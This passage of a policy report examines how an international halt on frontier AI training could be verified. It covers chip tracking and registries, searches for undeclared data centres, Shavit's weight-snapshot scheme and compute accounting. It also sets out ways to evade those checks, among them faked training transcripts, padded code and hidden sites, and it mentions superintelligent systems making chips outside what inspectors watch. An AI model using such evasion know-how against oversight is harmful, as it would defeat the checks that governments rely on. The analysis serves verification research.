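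Some of this technology exists. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a Heritage Foundation commentary, mentions a demonstration of the timing method on H100s. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review investigation, adds that Nvidia would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling. Data from a customer's own monitoring tool is weak evidence for a verifier who suspects that customer.

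### How many chips have a known owner

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, an outsider working without inspections, traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78 per cent, to the company that owns them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners, and the remaining 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

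Ownership is also concentrated. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle hold about two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, up from around 60 per cent at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. A registry that began with these five companies would quickly cover most of that capacity, and the US government could compel them to take part.

However, a verifier cannot learn from an owner's name where the chips are or who uses them. Epoch AI counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, although OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their work on rented chips. Its separate list of large data centres covers only a minority of the world's capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, added estimates of how much computing capacity five leading developers use.

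The estimates come from company accounts, analysts and press reports. They leave smuggled chips out of the Chinese total, though these may still be counted under the company that first bought them. The 78 per cent is a good sign for a registry with legal powers, but it does not mean anyone has checked where those chips are today.

### Smuggling and the US export rules

American export controls are the closest thing to a real test of chip tracking. Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to certain countries. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the US government still allowed case-by-case sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in December 2026. A licence controls the sale, but officials have no routine way to see where a chip goes afterwards.

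Smugglers have taken advantage of this. *Pass the Chip Security Act*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, quotes the House select committee on China calling one case a "wake-up call" and describing smuggling as one way China is trying to catch up in AI. Losing 1,000 H100s to smugglers would hardly affect the balance of trade, but those chips could be enough to break a halt as strict as MIRI's within a month.

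It is hard to estimate from known cases how many chips smugglers move undetected. Congress has sought better information. In May 2026, the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) announced that the Senate had passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report smuggling.

The Chip Security Act would go further and require checks on chips after export. Representative Bill Huizenga offered a version of it in June for the annual defence bill. That version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to set the rules. The department could choose among several checks, including periodic audits, signed statements from trusted American companies, and location tests that use timed signals. It could also keep a record of every exported chip's location and current user, which would in effect be a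 registry.

The semiconductor industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet them. Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about this, according to Newsroom America.

Security is a more serious objection. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the plan to the Clipper chip, a US government encryption device with a deliberate backdoor, in which a researcher found a major flaw in 1994. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill explicitly forbids backdoors and kill switches. That overstates the June text, which says only that nothing in it directs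 the department to require a mechanism that hinders the chip, such as a kill switch, or one that seriously weakens its cybersecurity. Still, a location test needs neither kind of mechanism. The chip only has to identify itself with a signed reply to a timed message, whereas the Clipper chip gave the government a way to read private messages.

The bill may also be too weak to stop a determined smuggler. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, notes that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, not random ones, so operators might have time to put chips back before a visit. The department need not choose inspections at all. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimated that an earlier version would require ten more government employees and $12 million up to 2031. That would pay for writing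 rules and processing licences, but not for a large team of inspectors.

The biggest gap for a halt is that the June text exempts every chip inside the United States. The Commerce Department could also waive the rules if they put American companies at too great a disadvantage. These exceptions make sense in a law against smuggling to China, but a Chinese government that had agreed to a halt would want the same information about American chips.

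The bill is close to becoming law. Faisal reported that by 4 December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to add it to the defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking equipment. Four days later the House text included all three, and Congress was on course to pass them within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

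### Would tracking survive a lower limit?

Koopmanschap and Barten expect control of new chips to keep working even if the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. A verifier tracks each chip individually, so the method is the same whether a violation takes a hundred chips or a hundred thousand. If tracking failed, governments could stop production altogether, because so few factories make the chips. They accept that stealing enough chips in transit would become easier, but see no cluster size at which the system would stop working.

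That is true of the method, but a lower limit leaves much less room for mistakes. The table shows how many H100s it would take to reach each limit in one year at 40 per cent utilisation, and compares this with the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count. Those chips vary in speed, so the proportions are approximate.

| Training limit | H100s needed to reach it in a year | Proportion of 20.2 million chips |
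|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 80,000 | 1 in 250 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 800 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 80 | 1 in 250,000 |

With a limit of 10^27 FLOP, tens of thousands of chips could be missing from a registry without making a violation possible within a year. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, ten missing servers would be enough to make one possible in that time. A registry of millions of items is unlikely to be accurate enough to prevent this, given ordinary errors, breakages and theft. Tracking could still keep the number of missing chips small, but under a strict limit the verifier would also have to search for them.

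A state could also evade chip tracking by building a secret factory. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this infeasible today for frontier AI chips because the factory would be too large and complex. If simpler chips became good enough, a state might manage to hide a factory, though it would still be easier to find than the small data centres that could do the training.

Chinese factories that operate openly are a more immediate problem. Epoch AI's Chinese total already includes Huawei's Ascend processors, and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has produced advanced chips for Huawei without EUV machines. Records from ASML and TSMC would not reveal that output. Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any factory that inspectors cannot track. In China, only the Chinese government could enforce this. If it joined the halt, inspectors could count chips at SMIC as they would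 at TSMC. Otherwise, other countries could only restrict the equipment and materials that Chinese factories still buy abroad.

The United States is already trying to align its controls on chipmaking technology with those of its allies through the MATCH Act, set out in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that China had denounced the plan to put the three export bills into the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains. Tighter controls may slow Chinese chipmaking for some years, but they also give China a stronger reason to make every part of the chain at home. If China succeeds, foreign suppliers will lose their leverage, and tracking new chips will depend on China's consent.

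AI itself could also weaken control of the supply chain. Scher and Thiergart warn that superintelligent systems might find ways to make advanced chips without the factories and machines that inspectors watch. They doubt anyone can now design a tracking system that would withstand this.

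## Finding undeclared data centres

A registry that starts at the factory cannot account for chips that a government or company left out of its declaration when the agreement began, so someone has to search for them. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how the search gets harder as the hidden site gets smaller, using facilities of 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents. At roughly one kilowatt per chip, these would draw about 100, 10, 1 and 0.1 megawatts.

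They conclude that searchers could find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody was trying to hide them, but that smaller sites would be much harder to find. If a state was hiding its chips, a verifier could not rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be hard to hide.

### Satellite and aerial images

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, so its most visible feature is usually its cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a guide to how the research group maps large AI data centres, lists three features that together distinguish one from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. Analysts can estimate a site's power from the number and size of the fans. One Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling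 towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI calculated from this a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document.

Smaller data centres can use more ordinary cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 H100-equivalents would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a large array of towers beside such a small building would look odd. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the operator could use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

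The main evidence for a cut-off near 10 megawatts is Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program that identifies data centres in satellite images. In Clymer's test, it found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Four sites is a very small sample, and a program that could find half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about one time in sixteen. The test included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program might also work on sites somewhat below 10 megawatts.

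False alarms matter too, because a program that wrongly flagged one building in a thousand would produce a thousand false leads for every million it checked. Some large data centres also lack the usual signs. Epoch AI points out that Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one building can house tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as operators pack more power into each building.

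Infrared images could help, since a working data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range day and night. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes infrared as particularly promising for finding concealed sites. But Scher and Thiergart warn that satellite data is unlikely to show whether a data centre runs AI or something else. Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate a separate size limit for infrared.

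Satellites can photograph a state's territory without its permission. The IAEA already uses satellite images to check what states report about their nuclear sites and to plan inspections. Drones and aircraft provide finer detail and side views, but a state with something to hide can close its airspace to them.

### What Epoch AI's map shows

Epoch AI has tested this kind of search on a large scale. Koopmanschap and Barten wrote in July 2026 that it had located the facilities housing 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI's map of these facilities has grown quickly since. It estimated that the map covered 44 per cent of global AI computing capacity by mid-September and 46 per cent by 3 December, the latter with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. These later figures measure computing capacity rather than the number of chips, so they are not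 directly comparable with the 15 per cent.

A small private group has therefore found close to half of the world's AI capacity without any power to demand records, but it mostly looked for very large sites that nobody was hiding. The 96 data centres on Epoch AI's list total 15.1 gigawatts. Their average of about 157 megawatts is nearly sixteen times the size at which Clymer's program began to miss sites.

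Epoch AI also usually has a lead before it looks at images. For example, after a *New York Times* report mentioned Amazon data centres in Mississippi, Epoch AI's analysts searched Madison County for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings from an Amazon site in Indiana. They also use building permits, company announcements and social media posts. Most of the sites are in the United States, where such documents are often public. Epoch AI acknowledges that it may miss many sites below 100 megawatts, and that together these sites could hold a significant share of the world's AI capacity.

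### Electricity records

Most commercial buildings use much less electricity at night, whereas a data centre draws a large and fairly steady load around the clock. A verifier with access to a power company's records could look for this pattern.

Many other customers use as much electricity as a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten mention metal smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals as examples at 10 megawatts. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 American cryptocurrency mines with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. That is an average of 75 megawatts each, as much power as 75,000 H100s use.

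There are also many ordinary data centres. *Compute at Scale* (2023), a study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, estimated that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide exceeded 10 megawatts, with 70 per cent confidence, and that 10,000 to 30,000 exceeded 0.1 megawatts. The first range is probably too low, because the study missed some Chinese facilities and some that companies run for themselves. The study gives no figure for sites above 1 megawatt, but their number must lie between those for the other two thresholds. A hidden site drawing 0.1 megawatts, enough for 100 H100s, would use no more electricity than many cold stores or telephone exchanges, and the United States alone has millions of mid-sized commercial electricity customers.

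Electricity records are therefore most useful for checking a building that already looks suspicious. Suppose satellite images had a 70 per cent chance of revealing a site and electricity records had a 50 per cent chance. If the two methods failed independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.3 × 0.5, or 85 per cent. But a government hiding a data centre could interfere with both. The verifier would also need help from the power company, which that government might control. Koopmanschap and Barten think active concealment could defeat this method at any size.

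### Purchase records

Baker suggests monitoring purchases of the equipment used to build and run data centres. Baker and colleagues note that a data centre contains many specialised components besides its chips, so a supplier's records might expose a site that looks ordinary from above. Customs records could show such equipment crossing a border. These methods need help from suppliers and customs services. They work less well if a country makes the equipment itself, or if a site is small, because small sites buy less and leave fewer records.

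Chip sales records give a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the roughly 4.5 million chips without a named owner, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Most of those would probably belong to ordinary companies, so a single secret cluster of a million chips is very unlikely.

Smuggling makes this ceiling less reliable. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000.

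The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has published a plan for a US–Chinese agreement, is more optimistic. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that the group thinks the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips, mainly by finding the giant data centres and following customer records from Nvidia and TSMC. Of 20.2 million chips, the remaining 1.5 per cent would be about 300,000, which is still enough for a major violation.

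### Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies

Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence among six methods that could each verify compliance on its own if fully developed. They treat satellite images and inspections of suspect sites only as supplements, because a determined state could get around them.

Their reason is that large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 listed 529, and Google's on Gemini listed 1,254. These lists probably leave out many others who might notice a violation, such as builders and maintenance staff. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be

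1 − 0.99^287 ≈ 94 per cent.

With only 20 people, it would be 18 per cent. In practice the chances are not independent, since whoever runs a secret project would choose loyal staff and watch them closely. Such a project also needs fewer people as AI takes over more software engineering and research.

A good whistleblower programme would offer anonymity and perhaps money, and would let employees check confidentially what their employer had told the verifier. Verifiers would also meet staff regularly in person, to make it harder for a government to silence employees. These meetings would require the government's cooperation. Scher and colleagues add that people working on a secret project may report it because they fear superintelligence themselves.

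Employees might accidentally reveal a violation in interviews, for example by giving inconsistent answers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes funding research into lie detection for interviews with high-risk researchers and with officials likely to know about secret projects. Baker and colleagues accept that better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

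Intelligence agencies can search for undeclared data centres without the other government's consent. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that they first identify people and organisations likely to take part in forbidden research, then use informants and intercepted communications, much as they have to find secret weapons programmes. They could also run sting operations, posing as a secret project to find chip owners who would rent or sell to one. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, recommends that agencies develop ways to monitor AI computation unilaterally.

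The record of such searches is mixed. According to Baker and colleagues, the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies. But before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American and British intelligence described stocks of banned weapons that nobody later found. Under a halt, a similar mistake could lead to sanctions or an attack on a country that had complied.

Human sources have one clear advantage over satellites. They could still work if a developer spread its training over many small sites, because their usefulness depends on how many people know about the project. Hiding a site more elaborately can also require more contractors, each of whom might talk.

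### Inspecting a suspect site

An inspector inside a building can identify AI chips whether there are a hundred or a hundred thousand, but someone first has to work out which building to visit. If other methods narrowed the search to 200 suspect buildings in one country, visiting them all would take ten years at the MIRI draft's maximum of 20 challenge inspections a year.

Sensors near a building could help narrow the list by picking up noise, electromagnetic emissions or vibrations from cooling equipment. They may be especially useful for underground sites, which satellite images can miss. But somebody has to install them close by, so Koopmanschap and Barten regard them as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search. Intercepting a site's internet traffic is less promising, because most communication during training is between chips on the site's internal network.

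Inspectors should search declared data centres too, since an operator could keep unregistered chips among the registered ones or in a part of the building that supposedly contains none. Baker suggests borrowing a method from the IAEA, whose inspectors compare nuclear facilities with their plans, including during construction, to check for hidden rooms.

### What a hidden site could train

The table shows how long a site of each size would need to reach various amounts of training compute at 40 per cent utilisation. The second column summarises Koopmanschap and Barten's findings on physical detection when nobody is hiding the site.

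| Size in H100-equivalents | Physical detection without concealment | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Reliable | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 10,000 | Mostly works | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Much harder | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 80 years |
| 100 | No distinctive outward sign | 290 days | 8 years | 80 years | 800 years |

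A site of only 100 chips could break MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in under ten months while looking like any other small commercial building. Regulators therefore cannot enforce a limit this low with satellite images and electricity records, even against an operator who makes no effort to hide. Enforcement would depend on informants and on how many chips were unaccounted for when tracking began.

The searchers' position is better at 10^25 FLOP, the example that Al Ramiah and colleagues give, but still weak. A site with 10,000 chips would need 29 days to do that much computation, and searchers would probably notice it if nobody concealed it. A site with 1,000 chips could finish in 290 days, and searchers might well miss it.

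The 10^27 FLOP limit favoured by Aguirre and by Miotti and colleagues is the only one in the four proposals that physical searches could plausibly enforce. A site with 10,000 chips would need eight years to exceed it. A site with 100,000 could exceed it in 290 days, but would be difficult to hide. The other limits in these two proposals are harder to enforce. Miotti and colleagues' ban on fast clusters starts at about 10,000 H100s, which is about the smallest size satellites can reliably find, and their licensing requirement starts at about 100, far below that size.

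A verifier may have more time than the table suggests, because preparing a large site takes longer than many of these training runs. Epoch AI can follow construction in satellite images from when the land is first cleared, often over many months. A verifier would have much less warning if the building already existed.

More efficient chips will help a cheater, because satellite images and electricity records reveal heat and power use, and a newer chip does more computation for the same power. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has about 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt, by Epoch AI's figures. At that ratio, a 10-megawatt site would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 24 days instead of 29.

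Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their cut-off of 10,000 is uncertain. It rests on a single public analysis, which shows that sites of that size can be detected but does not establish the smallest site that a better-funded search could find. They describe active concealment as under-investigated and their conclusions about it as very uncertain. Intelligence agencies may also have unpublished methods, so the smallest detectable site could be considerably smaller.

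Secret detection methods would help the country that has them more than they would help an agreement. If American agencies could find a site of 1,000 chips in China, the US government might feel safe signing a strict limit. But the Chinese government would still need its own evidence about sites in the United States, and the Americans might not share their evidence for fear of revealing how they got it.

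## Checking what a declared data centre is running

Inspectors can count the chips in a declared data centre, but they cannot see what the chips are computing. Suppose a Chinese company says that the 100,000 chips at one of its sites only run inference for customers, and the US government wants to check. The company will not hand over everything on its machines, because that would include its customers' data and its models' weights (parameters), which anyone could then copy. Testing the company's public chatbot would not be enough either. Baker and colleagues point out that such tests miss models a company uses only internally, and that a dishonest company might recognise a test and respond differently.

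A halt gives the verifier a narrower job than most AI rules would. The verifier needs to know how much computation went into training each model, but not what the model tells its users. It has to measure that computation precisely, because even one per cent of a 100,000-chip site is 1,000 chips, enough to reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 29 days. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for large-scale computing, meaning thousands of chips working for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months would do about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times that limit.

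### Shavit's scheme

Several later proposals build on a scheme that Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out for monitoring large training runs. (Chinchilla is a language model from DeepMind.) A model's weights change throughout training, in a way that the data and settings almost completely determine. A copy of the weights from one moment can therefore identify the run that produced them. The scheme has five steps:

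1. **Log.** At random moments, a chip's firmware (its built-in software) pauses the chip briefly and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. It also computes a hash of this snapshot, a short code that would come out differently if anyone altered the snapshot. The operator stores the snapshot, while the hash goes somewhere the operator cannot change it.
2. **Keep a transcript.** For every run, the developer saves the training data in order, the settings, and full copies of the weights at intervals, known as checkpoints. At first the verifier receives only hashes of this material.
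3. **Inspect chips.** The verifier picks chips at random, confirms their serial numbers, reads their stored hashes and looks for signs of tampering. An operator that does not want inspectors in the building can send the chips to a neutral site.
4. **Re-run samples.** The developer says which run produced each snapshot. On a small, isolated cluster that both sides trust, the verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and checks that the weights come out nearly the same.
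5. **Apply the limit.** Software on the same cluster uses the confirmed transcript to calculate how much computation the run used. Only the result leaves the cluster.

The snapshots must come at random moments, because an operator who knew when to expect one could load other weights just beforehand. Developers must also keep transcripts of small runs, since a fragment of weights does not show how large a run it came from. Inference is simpler to check because the weights stay fixed, so every snapshot should match a declared model.

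#### How many chips to inspect

The verifier needs to find only one incriminating chip from each forbidden run. If there are C chips in total, and N of them could finish the run in a year, Shavit's formula simplifies to roughly

inspections per year ≈ 2.4 × C / N

for a 90 per cent chance of detection. Each inspected chip has a chance of N/C of having taken part. For a 90 per cent chance of at least one hit, the expected number of hits must be about 2.3, because e^−2.3 is about 0.1. Shavit assumes that each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average, which leaves a 5 per cent chance that it logs none in a 30-day period. That raises the 2.3 to 2.4.

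The table gives some of Shavit's results, which assume H100s working at peak speed and a verifier who wants to catch each run within 30 days of its end.

| Size of run | Inspections a year among 1,000 chips | Among 100,000 chips | Among 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3) | 243 | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP (Google's PaLM) | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
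| 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | Not given | 60 | 6,020 |

Shavit also considers a future with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching runs of about 10^25 FLOP would then take 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

A stricter limit needs a much larger organisation. For a limit of 10^24 FLOP and the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count, all treated as H100s, the same formula gives about 1.5 million inspections a year and 1,500 inspectors. Even then, Shavit's scheme guarantees detection only for runs at least twice the size of the limit, because snapshots taken before a run passes the limit show no violation.

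The inspectors may also catch the run only after it has ended, which is too late. Shavit proposes designing inspections to detect runs at a fraction of the limit and inspecting chips continuously, so that inspectors catch a large run while it is still small. Detecting runs at a tenth of MIRI's limit would take about 15 million inspections a year, or three-quarters of all the chips. Early detection looks practical at limits of 10^26 FLOP and above. For a limit as low as MIRI's, the chips would have to send their logs remotely, and Shavit doubts that anyone could trust such logs from a state with unlimited physical access to the chips.

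#### Faked transcripts and exempt chips

A developer might also invent a transcript. For example, it could claim that a snapshot shows the random weights a model starts with. Shavit would require developers to generate the starting weights with a known procedure, so that the verifier can check them. Developers could also commit to their data and settings before training. They could not then tailor a false transcript to a snapshot, because they would not yet know what it would contain. Committing in advance works less well when a model generates its own training data as it learns.

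Shavit left open the problem of how to check training transcripts securely. Other researchers had already fooled an earlier technique, and a state might be willing to use twice the computation of the original run to fake a record of it. The verifier has one advantage, because the developer must submit its transcript without knowing every test the verifier will apply.

Another gap is that AI chips can also do other work, such as running climate models, which produces no training transcript. Shavit saw no simple way for firmware to distinguish this work from training, and concludes that some chips would have to remain exempt for now. Under a halt, a dishonest operator would use the exempt chips for the forbidden run, so the verifier would have to keep their number very small or check them by other means.

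#### What researchers have added since

Most of the later progress concerns re-running work. Baker and colleagues describe 2023 experiments in which Choi and colleagues found that a model retains its most recent training data better than other data. A verifier can use this to test whether a checkpoint came from the point in training that the developer claims. Putting the training data in a verifiably random order also defeats attacks that depend on a carefully chosen sequence.

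Re-running training rarely gives exactly the same numbers, because chips round results slightly differently from one run to the next. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) therefore uses hashes to check whether anyone has changed the records, and a numerical comparison to check whether the repeated calculation is close enough to the original. The method divides the work into blocks that the checker can verify separately and in parallel. *OVIG* (2026) instead compares gradients, the adjustments that training makes to the weights, and sets the acceptable difference by experiment. It argues that exact repetition is hard on systems tuned for speed, and that making them repeatable can raise costs.

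Both methods are for customers who want to check a company that trains or runs a model for them. That company might cut corners, but a verifier under a halt may face a government that controls the operator, the chip designer and the factory.

### Six layers of verification

In July 2025, Baker and colleagues proposed combining three technical layers with the whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies that also help to find undeclared sites, so that verification would not depend on any single scheme.

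| Layer | What it contributes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Security features in AI chips | Signed records of the code, data and models that a chip used | Current chips are probably hackable, and fixing them may mean replacing them |
| 2. Network taps | Copies of data passing between chips or servers | The most revealing taps require redesigned hardware |
| 3. Analog sensors | Measurements such as power use, to check that declared work accounts for the chips' time | Estimates are imprecise |
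| 4. Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff who know of a violation | A violator can choose a few loyal people |
| 5. Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies that staff reveal by accident | Staff may lie well |
| 6. National intelligence | Evidence gathered without the other side's consent | Third parties find it hard to check |

Governments could start on the last three layers soon, since these need little new technology. It will probably be possible to circumvent the first three until researchers solve a list of open problems. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with pilot projects, followed by attacks by expert teams and then mass production.

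The layers of verification protect one another. To defeat a chip's security features, a government would need specialists to find a flaw, staff to tamper with the chips, or people at a factory to alter the design, and any of them could become an informant. One hardware security academic told the researchers that the United States has only 100 to 200 people in the field, including graduate students, so a verifier could plausibly offer most of them a confidential way to report.

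However, the technical layers are not fully independent of one another. Power sensors can show that a chip was busy but not what it was doing, so that layer also depends on re-running declared work. Taps outside the servers depend on re-runs too, because they capture too little of the traffic to show on their own what was run. A reliable way of faking re-runs would therefore weaken both layers.

Baker and colleagues give some partial figures but no total cost or timetable. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, which is a strong reason to prefer devices that engineers can add to existing chips. A precise system might still need a sensor or tap for every chip, which would mean millions of devices. Storing inference records would add about 0.01 per cent to the cost of inference. Research funding was far smaller, with $4.1 million in 2024 for one family of devices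 and a further $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for hardware mechanisms more broadly.

### Inspectors, cameras and network taps

Human inspectors are the quickest option. MIRI says they could start almost immediately, using current technology to count chips, examine them for tampering, check a site's security and install cameras. Most data centres already have security cameras, but a verifier would need tamper-evident ones like the IAEA's, which show signs if somebody has opened or altered them. Cameras can confirm that nobody has moved a chip, added a cable or removed a sensor, but they can't show what the chips are computing.

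A network tap copies the data passing along a connection, and its usefulness depends on where engineers put it. A tap between individual chips could capture almost everything, but it would be hard to build because those connections carry around a terabyte per second, use proprietary technology and often sit inside the same package as the chip. Taps between servers are easier to build because the data moves at about a tenth of that speed and the designs are more open. Even these would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so the verifier could keep only a sample.

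Much less data crosses the edge of the building than moves around inside it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a tap that would cover every link between the data centre and the outside world. It would add as little delay as possible and send the verifier only hashes, not the text of customers' questions or the model's answers. The design is for sites that serve language models to outside customers, which is the declared use a verifier would most often need to check.

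A tap at the edge stops the operator from inventing inference after the fact, because every answer the operator later declares has to match a hash recorded at the time. It cannot capture the data that chips exchange among themselves inside the building during a training run, but the total amount of inference recorded can help show whether any chips are unaccounted for. Processing one token with a 100-billion-parameter model takes about 2 × 10^11 FLOP, so 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would process about 200 million tokens a second. If the records showed only half that, the operator would have to explain what the other chips were doing.

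An operator may encrypt the traffic inside its data centre to protect its models from foreign hackers, and a tap on encrypted traffic is of little use without the keys. Baker and colleagues suggest releasing the keys only to analysis chips that the operator supervises.

### Accounting for the chips' time

If declared inference fully explains how a site's chips spent their time, none was left for a secret training run. To test this, the verifier compares the hours the chips were running, which electricity meters can show, with the hours the declared work should have taken:

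chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

The uncertain term is utilisation. Suppose 10,000 H100s run for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and the operator declares 10^25 FLOP of inference. If the verifier assumes 40 per cent utilisation, the declared work accounts for 7.0 million chip-hours, nearly the whole total. But if the operator really achieved 50 per cent, the work took only 5.6 million. The remaining 1.6 million would be enough for a secret run of 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly three times MIRI's limit.

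The verifier could assume 50 per cent utilisation to be safe. An honest operator that managed only 40 per cent would then be unable to explain 22 per cent of its chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest helping honest operators reach the assumed utilisation. But utilisation can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent depending on the work, the hardware and the software, so it is hard to say what an efficient operator should achieve.

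More detailed power measurements might narrow the range. A chip's power use follows a pattern over time that depends on what it is doing, and the verifier could compare this pattern with one from the declared work. The most precise measurements need a sensor between each chip and its power supply, and inspectors would have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators.

A simpler use of such measurements is workload classification, which means sorting activity into broad types such as training and inference. MIRI suggests that verifiers first study sample workloads from the site to learn what harmless activity looks like. Classification is attractive for a halt because it needs no access to code or data. But a cheater can try to disguise training as something else, and some kinds of training now include a lot of inference. Classification can therefore help verifiers decide where to look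 more closely, but it is too crude to show that a site is complying with the halt.

#### Re-running declared work

The verifier also has to check that the declared inference took place. An operator could declare the same work twice, or claim to have used a large model while serving customers with a smaller one and training on the freed chips. The verifier could detect the smaller model by re-running a sample of requests on the declared model, because the two models' answers would differ.

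Inference should be easier to repeat exactly than training. Baker and colleagues identify six reasons why the same request can produce different answers, including deliberate randomness in the choice of words, rounding, and how the system groups requests. They find a fairly simple remedy for each. The operator can record its random numbers, use whole-number arithmetic, which gives the same total whatever the order of the additions, and repeat whole groups of requests.

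The number of checks is manageable. If the verifier re-runs n randomly chosen pieces of work and all of them match, it can be 95 per cent confident that less than about 3/n of the declared work is false. On a site with 100,000 H100s, the 80 chips needed to reach 10^24 FLOP in a year are 0.08 per cent of the chips. Ruling out false declarations of that size with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3,750 checks, which a computer could do automatically.

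This result covers only work that the operator declared. The verifier doesn't sample undeclared work, so it still depends on the much rougher accounting of chip-hours to detect it. A cheater could also pad code so that it appears to do more calculation than it does, or design a model whose answers take little compute to predict. The verifier can respond by asking for intermediate results as well as final answers. Baker and colleagues call padded code the hardest of these tricks to counter.

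### Limiting what the chips can do

The verifier could make a forbidden training run impractical instead of watching for one. Chips training a model together must keep exchanging updates, whereas a chatbot's answers are small amounts of text. MIRI therefore proposes limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips. In a simple training set-up, each group must share an update for every parameter after each batch. If a model has 100 billion parameters and each update takes two bytes, that is 200 gigabytes. Sending it once over a connection limited to one gigabit per second would take about 27 minutes, and a training run needs many thousands of such exchanges.

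Inspectors can verify a limit on connection speeds between groups of chips by checking cables and network equipment, which is much easier than checking software and does not require the operator to reveal anything about its models. Connections inside each group would have to stay fast, because large models need several chips even for inference, so a group could still train a model slowly by itself. Training methods that communicate less often also weaken the limit, as MIRI acknowledges.

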